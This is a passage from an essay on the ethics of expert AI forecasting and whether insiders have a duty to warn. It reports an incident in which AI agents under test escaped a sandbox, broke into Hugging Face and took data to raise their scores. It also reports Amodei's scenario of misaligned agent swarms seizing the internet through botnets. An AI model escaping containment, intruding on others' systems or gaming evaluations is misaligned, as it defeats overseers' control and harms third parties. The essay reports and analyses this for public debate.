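- An economic barrier exists when the ideas are there but the money or the computing power is not.
- A people barrier exists when too few able researchers are available.

Dreyfus had seen slow progress and inferred a Turing barrier. Papert thought shortages of money and people explained more, since the programs Dreyfus discussed were very small experiments on very small computers. Even if those computers had been too weak for the task, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might not be. Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered this possibility, which was a good one to raise in 1968.

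Papert's chapter "Liars?" defends Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent while their chess program lost, and had accused Simon of implying, in his 1962 article on brilliant finishes, that the chess prediction had almost come true. Papert replied that the article described rules that human subjects followed to find checkmating combinations, not a computer program, and that Simon had explained he was calling the rules a "program" by analogy. Simon mentioned the role of checks in four places. He conjectured that similar rules would work in a wider class of positions, but he set out his facts and reasons so that readers could judge for themselves. Four months later the three men published a sober account of how badly machines played chess, and Dreyfus himself quoted from it.

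This is a good defence of the articles, though it comes from a leading AI researcher and not a neutral judge. It doesn't justify the ten-year deadline, because a researcher can be frank about his program's defeats in 1963 and still have promised too much in 1957. Papert said little about the deadline, remarking only that Dreyfus had not directly criticised Simon for his optimism.

### What a speaker must know before predicting

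Simon labelled his four predictions, in a sense, by calling them predictions. How much that excuses depends on what a person claims about their own knowledge when they say "I predict". To work this out, philosophers of language ask what must be true of a speaker before they may properly say something.

The usual starting point is Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that he compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without authority. On his account, the rule is part of what asserting is, just as the rules of chess are part of what chess is.

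This rule would forbid most forecasts, because forecasters seldom know what will happen. Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, nevertheless accepts it for unhedged predictions. He discusses a naval captain who tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." If the lieutenant asks how he knows, the captain will naturally admit that he doesn't, and retreat to "my prediction is that they will". Benton takes the retreat as a sign that the captain's first statement was a claim to knowledge. He thinks listeners often let such statements pass because in an emergency somebody has to predict, and everyone understands that knowledge is not available.

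*Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2014) proposes a weaker rule for speakers who say openly that they are predicting. They may predict something if and only if they properly expect it, which means that they think it more likely than not and their evidence supports this. This places prediction between a guess, which needs no evidence, and an assertion, which needs knowledge. A guarantee requires the speaker to know that they know. Benton and Turri also suggest that the standard for a conjecture might be suspicion, which takes less commitment than expectation. If so, someone who says "I conjecture" promises the audience less than someone who says "I predict".

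Cariani, in *On Predicting*, agrees that the two ways of predicting differ. "I predict that she will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds normal, while "She will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds wrong. He concludes that sentences like "I predict that she will win" are not assertions, while sentences like "She will win" are usually both assertions and predictions. He then gives three conditions for predicting properly: the evidence shared by speaker and audience must leave the matter open, there must be a serious possibility that later evidence will settle it, and the speaker must properly expect what they predict.

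Cariani's standard for proper expectation is less strict than Benton and Turri's. He requires only that the outcome be more likely than each of the relevant alternatives. A football fan may therefore predict that Spain will win the World Cup without believing that Spain is more likely than not to win.

Simon's chess prediction fares differently under these rules. It would have broken the knowledge rule if he had stated it flatly, because nobody in 1957 knew that it would come true. But Simon introduced his list with the words "I am willing to make the following predictions", according to the text given in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020). On Cariani's account, that preface withdraws the claim to know. Under Benton and Turri's rule, Simon then needed evidence that made a machine champion by 1967 more likely than not. His evidence, several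 programs that could handle the rudiments of chess, fell well short of that standard.

Cariani's rule is harder to apply. The sentence meets his first two conditions, since nobody at the banquet could settle the matter and everybody would know the answer by November 1967. The third condition depends on what the alternatives are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Simon had given a machine a 35% chance of first taking the title by 1967, 25% in the following decade, 20% in the decade after that, and 20% later or never. If the alternatives are the separate periods, he could properly predict the first one even though he thought he would probably be wrong, but he could not if the only alternative is that no machine wins by 1967, since he would have given that a 65% chance.

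Everyone knows that many teams compete in a World Cup, so predicting a winner at long odds misleads nobody. A dated forecast has no such known set of alternatives, so someone who hears "within ten years" from an expert will assume that the expert thinks it likely. Benton and Turri's stricter rule is therefore better for dated forecasts.

Simon labelled his four dated predictions but not his boldest forecast, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems that people can. This claim came closest to AGI, yet he presented it as part of the simplest summary he could give of the situation, without "I predict" or any similar phrase. By both Benton's and Cariani's standards, this was an assertion, so he represented himself as knowing it. Still, these are rules about the proper use of certain sentences, and breaking them is not necessarily wicked.

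### A limit on how far ahead to look

A correctly labelled conjecture can still be about a machine that nobody can describe. In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar proposed a limit on such speculation while defending anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems before they arise. Critics of anticipatory ethics say that it feeds hype, because anyone who warns about what powerful AI will do must agree with the companies selling AI that it will be powerful. They also say that it treats the technology as if it alone determined the outcome, and that its predictions are usually poor.

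Lazar recommends a form of epistemic humility in which we stop predicting how everything will turn out and ask conditional questions instead. His main example is the language model agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Such agents were still unreliable when he wrote, and he described futures in which they stopped improving, matched a competent computer user, or outperformed people at everything. He thought it more useful to ask how each future would affect society than to bet on one. For instance, he expected capable agents to concentrate power further because a few large platform companies already dominate the digital economy. He presented this as a hazard that designers and governments could address, not as a prediction of where the world was heading.

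He also kept the conditions within what he called the technological horizon, meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now. The systems must be plausible extensions of existing ones, and the institutions around them must stay roughly as they are. If either can vary freely, the possibilities multiply until one speculation is about as good as another. Turing made a similar point at the end of his paper, writing that "we can only see a short distance ahead", although he had also made a fifty-year forecast.

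Lazar gave two answers to the charge of feeding hype. The first was that calling something hype does not refute demonstrated progress, and that an accurate description of a fast-moving technology may sound exaggerated. That seems right. His second answer, that a conditional claim cannot plausibly contribute to hype, was too hasty. If an expert spends an evening discussing the claim that "if agents can do all office work, millions of people will lose their jobs", listeners may reasonably suspect that he doesn't think the condition is remote, even though he hasn't said that agents will be able to do it. He can avoid giving that impression by saying how likely he thinks the condition is, or that he has no idea.

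The horizon is also hard to locate. Lazar thought that AI capable of transforming nearly every part of society probably lay within it, because such AI would probably resemble today's systems and come from the companies already leading the field. He accepted that reasonable experts disagree. Newell, Shaw and Simon were just as sure in 1958 that the power they wanted was only a moderate extrapolation from existing programs. Anyone who appeals to the horizon has to argue that the machine they are discussing falls within it.

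### When the label falls off

Turing's assurance that no harm can result assumes that a conjecture is still labelled as one when people repeat it. Papert's memo in The Daily Papert, though written to defend the researchers, contains some of the best evidence that the label is often lost. At the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, suggested some simple rules for proving theorems in geometry. Before anybody had written a program, people applied the rules by hand and got an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. As the story spread, it changed from "Minsky's rules suggested" a proof to "a program generated a new proof", and then to a computer inventing one. Ashby later praised Gelernter's program for this proof, which Papert says Gelernter never mentioned. Experts can make this mistake too, since Ashby had done fundamental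 work in cybernetics.

Papert had a similar experience. He once joked about a robot that would play ping-pong, and Dreyfus discussed it in print as a serious aim of the research. Papert complained that, despite many disclaimers, the public still saw the robot as part of the project.

Sceptics also drop caveats. When Dreyfus quoted Wiener's remark about how well chess machines played, he left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the machines go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". The New Yorker and other magazines repeated the story of the program that lost to a ten-year-old as a demonstration that AI was futile, although the program had not been completely debugged.

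People disagree about whether the original speaker should answer for any of this. Papert thought the speaker should not, at least when specialists write for one another. He accepted that naive readers might misunderstand Ashby, but replied that "scientific writing is not addressed to the ignorant and the naive". This is a reasonable defence of a technical journal article. Authors who had to guard against every misreading would tell their colleagues less, and whoever cuts out a qualification is usually more to blame than the author who included it. The defence is much weaker for an interview, a press release or a banquet speech, because the speaker has chosen an audience that cannot tell what is missing.

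It seems fair to hold speakers responsible for misreadings that they could foresee and easily prevent. Papert passes this test because he had little reason to expect that a joke would end up in a philosophy journal, and he corrected it when it did. Simon does less well, since he could have guessed that people would repeat his predictions without his warning. A few words of doubt in the same sentence as the date would have been harder to leave out. Turing's forecast does better because the five minutes and the 70% are part of the prediction, so omitting them changes the claim. Even so, he put the word "conjecture" in a different sentence, so people can quote the forecast without it.

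Dreyfus applied different standards to Simon's words and his own. He blamed Simon for the impression that the 1962 article left, although Simon had stated its limits. Then Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program beat him soundly. The newsletter SIGART printed the game, and its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. The literal wording supports him, but the report argued that digital computers were close to their limits, so readers would naturally take the phrase as a forecast. He can't hold Simon responsible for an impression while asking readers to go only by his own exact words.

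## The case for a duty to warn

An expert who says nothing in public breaks no rules about confidence or labelling, but if she has seen signs that a technology is becoming dangerous, her silence can mislead people as badly as an exaggerated claim would. Some AI researchers therefore think anyone who expects dangerous capabilities must say so, even while scientists disagree about what intelligence is and how advanced systems will behave.

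Intemann's account of inductive risk partly supports a duty to warn, because it includes the harm from withholding a claim that proves true. But her defence of Patricia Hunt's warning about baby bottles shows only that Hunt was entitled to speak. A duty to warn would also mean that keeping quiet would have been wrong.

### Why silence needs a reason

Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and finds cracks in its supports. She can't say when the bridge will fall, and her colleagues disagree about how such cracks spread. Drivers can't see the cracks, and they keep crossing partly because they assume an inspector would have told them about any danger. Few people would accept the unsettled science as her excuse for saying nothing. The argument about AI has the same form:

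1. People who build advanced AI have evidence about it that the public lacks.
2. Some of this evidence points to harm that would be grave and perhaps irreversible.
3. Governments, companies and researchers need time to prepare, so a warning that waits for a settled theory may come too late.
4. The public takes experts' silence as reassurance, especially when the same experts talk freely about the technology's benefits.
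5. An expert who stays silent therefore affects what happens to other people, and she has to justify her silence just as she would have to justify a false alarm.

A researcher who expects AI to develop a dangerous capability can sometimes justify withholding a warning, for instance if the details would help an attacker. But she can't justify it merely because the theory is unsettled, since that is when people most need the warning.

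The fourth step is an argument against silence based on the critics' own norm about public confidence. An expert who privately fears a disaster but sounds relaxed in public also breaks this norm, because she shows more confidence in the technology's safety than she has.

The third step is more questionable, because extra time helps only people who can use it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the same reasoning, a warning can come too early for researchers to act on. Legislators might still use it, since they can take years to pass a law.

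### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

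The signatories said that employees could not easily fill the gap. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

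The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. It also accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and, once a proper channel existed, use it before going to the public.

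"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" claims a right, which is less than a duty. But its signatories described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public", and if only a few people can speak, each one's silence matters more. It was also sensible to ask for the right first, because nobody can fairly blame employees for keeping quiet if speaking would cost them their savings.

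Most of the information they wanted permission to release already existed, such as what systems could do and whether safeguards worked. Forecasts were a smaller part of their request, though estimating how serious a risk is involves making one.

### The warnings of September 2026

The next major round of warnings followed an incident in July 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a machine learning company, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking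 the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, they have been reassuring the public about a risk that frightens them. Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his company shares would have vested, so he had less to gain from exaggerating than most insiders.

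Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend), wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another research lead, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

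In the extracts in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hubinger rated the extinction risk from present chatbots as low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, so confirmation from two of them is some evidence for it. But he overstated how widely the belief was held. In the same announcement he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a claim about the people building AI in general. Anthropic's staff are also not a random sample of AI researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of them joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Fear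 among people who chose an employer partly for its caution is weaker evidence of danger than the same fear among engineers with no such preference.

On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk sensibly, though he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume it was as low as 1%. The interviewer had given him the number, so his answer should not count as a second, independent estimate.

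Amodei published his essay three days later. He argued that AI had advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that companies should slow down. He conceded that the Hugging Face incident had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he thought a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within "6–12 months" such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

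This statement is more careful than the version many people read. In the summary of Berkowitz's *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Axios, 2026), Amodei warns that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now". That wording is defensible, but it omits the later end of the range, September 2027, and the condition that the swarm be as misaligned as the one in July. Hubinger's estimate also changed as it spread, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* attributed it to Coxon.

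Like Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1958, Amodei starts from what systems can do now and assumes that progress will continue. But he calls the result a worry and names the incident behind it, so a reader can dispute each part. The warning will be difficult to check because he only said what a swarm could do. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, that will not prove him wrong.

### Do the builders know best?

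The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists covering these warnings hardly asked where they came from. He said they assumed that the technology's makers "surely" know best, even though a junior researcher had started the debate with claims that were not new. Ball pointed out that AI's builders have long held a view of the human mind that conflicts with that of the scientists who study it. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that news coverage too readily believes people in the industry, whether they predict wonders or disasters, and ignores critics or labels them sceptics.

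The history of the field supports him. In 1957 few people knew more about problem-solving programs than Herbert Simon, but his chess prediction came true thirty years late. Someone who understands how a system works today does not necessarily know what its successors will do in five years, let alone how criminals, governments and markets will respond.

But much of what insiders reported in September was about the present or the past. Hubinger can know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence without a theory of the mind, because he leads the team working on it. OpenAI's engineers are better placed than any linguist to say how their agents got out of the sandbox. Insiders are witnesses to such facts, and even a junior 27-year-old can report them. The older books on AI risk that Ball cites, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), could not have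 supplied these facts. Bender says that society needs many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. Outside experts will be much better at this if insiders tell them what is happening.

Ball's criticism is stronger against Hinton, who no longer works at an AI company. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says in a documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he feels a duty to use it fully for this cause. This duty differs from the one in the five steps because it depends on having an audience, not on having evidence that others lack. Hinton has worked in the field for more than four decades, so his judgement deserves attention, but a Nobel prize for past discoveries does not make someone an authority on the chance of human extinction.

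Another of Ball's sources, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, fears that regulation designed around "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology people already have. Ball lists its present harms, including intellectual property theft and lost jobs. The duty to warn covers these harms too, and the evidence for them is often better. Warnings of extinction do draw attention away from them. But the two concerns can overlap. Agents that break into another company's systems are a problem now, and they may also be evidence about later machines.

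People who offer reassurance need grounds too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton's 10% estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right, but his own claim that there was virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 is also a forecast without a scientific measurement behind it. Hinton replied that nobody could accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. That is a good answer to Huang, but it also weakens Hinton's own estimate.

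If experts have a duty to warn, those who think a warning is mistaken have a similar duty to say so, since the public may read their silence as agreement. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute did so in CBS News's *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, where she said that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Amodei, by contrast, writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Both statements describe the present, so readers can compare them with what the systems do, once they have settled what "general" means.

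### Sharing evidence and giving a number

If an employee tells the public that agents escaped from a test and that her company has no plan for controlling much more capable ones, it isn't obvious that she must also state a probability of extinction. In the first step of the argument, she has a special responsibility because she knows things that other people don't. Once she has published what she knows, other people can make forecasts from the same evidence, and her forecast is one of many.

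Hinton has a reply to this. In October he told The Guardian that people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He is right that evidence alone may not be enough. Most people would see a flaw in an internal download service as a routine IT problem, partly because they lack an expert's judgement of what it means.

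But passengers who hear 10% will assume that somebody has inspected the bus or counted earlier crashes. Nobody has a comparable record for human extinction, and Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". People dispute whether these probabilities mean anything. Even if they do, an expert can explain why a danger is serious enough to act on without giving a percentage.

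A bare percentage also leaves out what the risk depends on. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern the technology. Hubinger did not say in his post whether his estimate assumed that companies would keep racing or slow down. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if the world allowed a completely unfettered race to build superintelligent robots. His estimate is no better supported than Hubinger's, but it is more useful because he tied it to a condition that people could change.

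The September statements therefore differ in how much an insider's position adds to them.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | Observation | Investigators with access to the records |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Observation about an employer | Other staff, or outside evaluators with similar access |
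| Senior people express fear in private | Report of other people's beliefs | Those people, perhaps in an anonymous survey |
| A more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet in 6–12 months | Conditional forecast | Security experts, in part |
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Forecast | Nobody at present |

The duty to share observations is stronger than the duty to forecast. It applies to anyone with access, whatever their rank, and they can fulfil it by reporting accurately. A duty to forecast is harder to establish because it arises only if the audience cannot see for itself why the observations matter. An expert can then fulfil it by stating what she expects, her evidence, and the conditions under which she expects it.

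Experts who report only what they have observed may find that few people listen. In August Anthropic published a report that raised its assessment of the risk from misbehaviour by its own models from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express. Specialists could examine the reasons and argue with them, as a good disclosure should allow. But a rise to "low" is unlikely to attract much public attention, whereas Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. An expert who wants the public to act will be tempted to say something more dramatic than her evidence supports.

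### High stakes and weak evidence

If extinction were so bad that even a minute chance of it required a warning, anyone who could imagine a terrible enough disaster would be obliged to announce it, and the public would get endless unfounded alarms.

A warning always needs some evidence, and how much it needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A useful test is whether the speaker has evidence that she would be less likely to see if the danger were not real. The July incident is such evidence that advanced agents may escape human control, because agents that reliably respected their limits would have stayed in the sandbox. It is much weaker evidence that such agents could kill everyone. A vivid story alone fails the test, because people can invent one equally well whether or not the disaster is coming.

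High stakes also do not justify sounding more certain than one is. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway recursive self-improvement. Three years later, Amodei described recursive self-improvement as only starting to happen. The engineer may well have seen something the public should have known about, but he could have reported it without claiming certainty about what would happen next.

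Even a well-supported warning is of little use to people who cannot act on it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for giving up his shares but called his message less valuable than it could have been. He mainly addressed other AI researchers, urging them to call for different conditions before training a superintelligent system they did not rigorously understand, but most of his readers do not work in an AI laboratory. Amodei's essay gave governments more that they could act on. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and that these countries then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

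Unlike Coxon, Amodei could also act on his own warning. On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. A researcher who resigns and speaks out may have done everything in his power, but a chief executive who believes his own warning has to do more than publish it, because he decides how fast his company builds the technology.

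## Which predictions depend on what intelligence is

Critics of confident prediction object that forecasters rely on unsettled premises. How much this matters depends on the prediction. Four examples, from least to most ambitious, are that an AI system will reach a stated score on a named benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) by a stated date, that AI will do most office work, that superintelligence will arrive, and that a machine will understand what people tell it or be conscious.

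The probability formula used earlier to test Simon's 1965 prediction can also measure how far a prediction F depends on a premise A. Rearranged, it is

P(F) = P(F if A is false) + P(A) × [P(F if A is true) − P(F if A is false)].

The difference in the square brackets is how much the prediction depends on the premise. Suppose one expert gives the premise a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, and they agree about everything else. If the bracketed difference is 5 percentage points, their forecasts will be only 4 points apart, and the public can ignore the disagreement. If it is 70 points, their forecasts will be 56 points apart, and a speaker who doesn't mention the premise leaves out most of what the audience needs.

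### Thinking as computation

Newell and Simon's lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, contains the best-known statement of the premise that thinking is computation. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

A physical symbol system is a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions. It has processes that create, change and destroy expressions. If an expression stands for an object, the system can use the expression to act on the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers closely resemble such systems.

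Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence, with the same scope as human action. They wrote that the hypothesis "could indeed be false" and that only evidence about the natural world could settle it. Simon had been much less open about his premises at the banquet in 1957.

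Most predictions assume much less than Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which is about what minds are made of. A prediction that a machine will do some task requires only that some program can produce the right results. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, but what they learn is spread over huge numbers of numerical settings, not written in expressions that a programmer chose. People can argue about whether such a network is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, but engineers did not have to settle that question to make the networks work.

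### Intelligence as one quantity

Forecasts of superintelligence often treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height, that a machine could have more of. Research on people gives this some support, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. In the leading theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, *g* sits above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and these sit above dozens of narrower ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore describes human intelligence as a hierarchy of interdependent abilities rather than a single undifferentiated trait.

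The pattern comes from comparing people with one another, so it may not hold for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted human tests to AI and scored ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with those scores would be gifted but have amnesia. Newell and Simon themselves denied that any single "intelligence principle" accounts for intelligence in all its forms.

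However, a forecaster can predict superintelligence without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. She needs only the weaker premise that machines can improve at nearly every important ability and that few of these abilities have a ceiling near the human level. Chess has no such ceiling, but nobody knows whether judging character or governing a country does.

### Whether tests measure what they name

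Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. As *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains, a task is a measuring instrument, while an ability is a construct that researchers infer from results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the usual checks on this inference: whether the test covers the whole ability or just the part that is easy to measure, whether its scores agree with outside evidence of the ability, and whether they rise and fall with scores on related tests but not unrelated ones. It finds that people who evaluate AI have given these checks limited attention.

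Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, connected the problem to an old complaint about the names researchers give their programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to label it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in the naming of benchmarks. The General Language Understanding Evaluation tested only a limited version of language understanding, and programs could answer correctly without that skill by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Yet when machines outscored people on it, headlines announced that AI was better than humans at understanding language.

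Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so her examples are out of date, but people still have to decide what a score means. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments where they must work out the goal themselves. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score reflects a real capability of the model and that software together. If someone had predicted a score of at least 90% without specifying the software, whether they were right would depend on which result was counted.

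### Whether trends continue

Nearly every forecast that gives a date extends a trend. Many recent ones rely on scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers add data and computing power. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the "scaling laws" describing this tendency are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, not properties of the universe. He is right, so the trend could stop. Marcus also argued that it had already begun to fade, but AI systems kept improving quickly in 2026, whether through scaling or by other means.

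This premise is empirical, and forecasters can compare it with the record of earlier trends. It is harder to know what the trend measures. Mitchell repeats Dreyfus's warning that success at narrow tasks may not be progress towards general intelligence. A graph of rising test scores supports a forecast of higher test scores, but it supports forecasts about anything else only if the tests measure something that carries over to other tasks.

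### Engineering ahead of theory

History supports the view that people can predict AI capabilities without a theory of intelligence. Engineers built useful steam engines before physicists had worked out thermodynamics. Newell and Simon called each new machine an experiment, and an experimenter doesn't need to know the result beforehand.

The history of AI gives an even better example. Most researchers in the 1970s expected intelligence to come from explicit symbols and rules. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that proved misguided. A forecaster who waited for experts to agree on a theory of intelligence might have relied on the wrong one.

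But this shows only that people can build such machines without a theory of intelligence, not that anyone can predict when they will. The success of deep learning surprised many experts, which is a reason to doubt their foresight. The computer scientist Terry Winograd, whom Mitchell quotes, compared AI in 1977 to alchemy. Researchers were mixing things to see what happened, and their results might one day support a proper science, as the alchemists' did. The alchemists learned a great deal without a theory of matter, but they also spent centuries expecting to turn lead into gold. Without a better theory, they couldn't have known that their methods would never work.

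Forecasts made without a theory of intelligence work best close to what people have already measured. Further ahead, current progress may not lead to the predicted capability, just as climbing a tree would never take Dreyfus's climber to the moon.

### An attempted proof of impossibility

One of the boldest negative predictions about AI grants that thinking is computation. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that people still cannot build a human-like mind in practice by training a machine on data. Being possible in principle is not enough, they say, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Their proof has four steps:

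1. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
2. She has to find a program, below some maximum size, that chooses human-like behaviour a little more often than chance. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000 possible ones, chance is 1%, and she must do slightly better.
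3. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples from an unknown source and is told that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that finding out which is true is intractable, meaning that the time required grows explosively as the problem gets larger.
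4. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples and seeing whether the resulting program beat chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does her problem.

In symbols, her program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as situations grow more complex, but not too fast. The bar is deliberately low, so that failing to clear it would be damning. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built within the next few decades or so will be "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

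Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the last step. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a method must handle almost any source of data, including sources constructed to be unlearnable, whereas Dr Ingenia's method has to handle only human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Similarly, proving that no fast method solves every sudoku of every size would not show that a newspaper sudoku is hard.

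Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well if "human behaviour" were replaced by the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. It would then prove that machines cannot feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but machines have done so since 2012.

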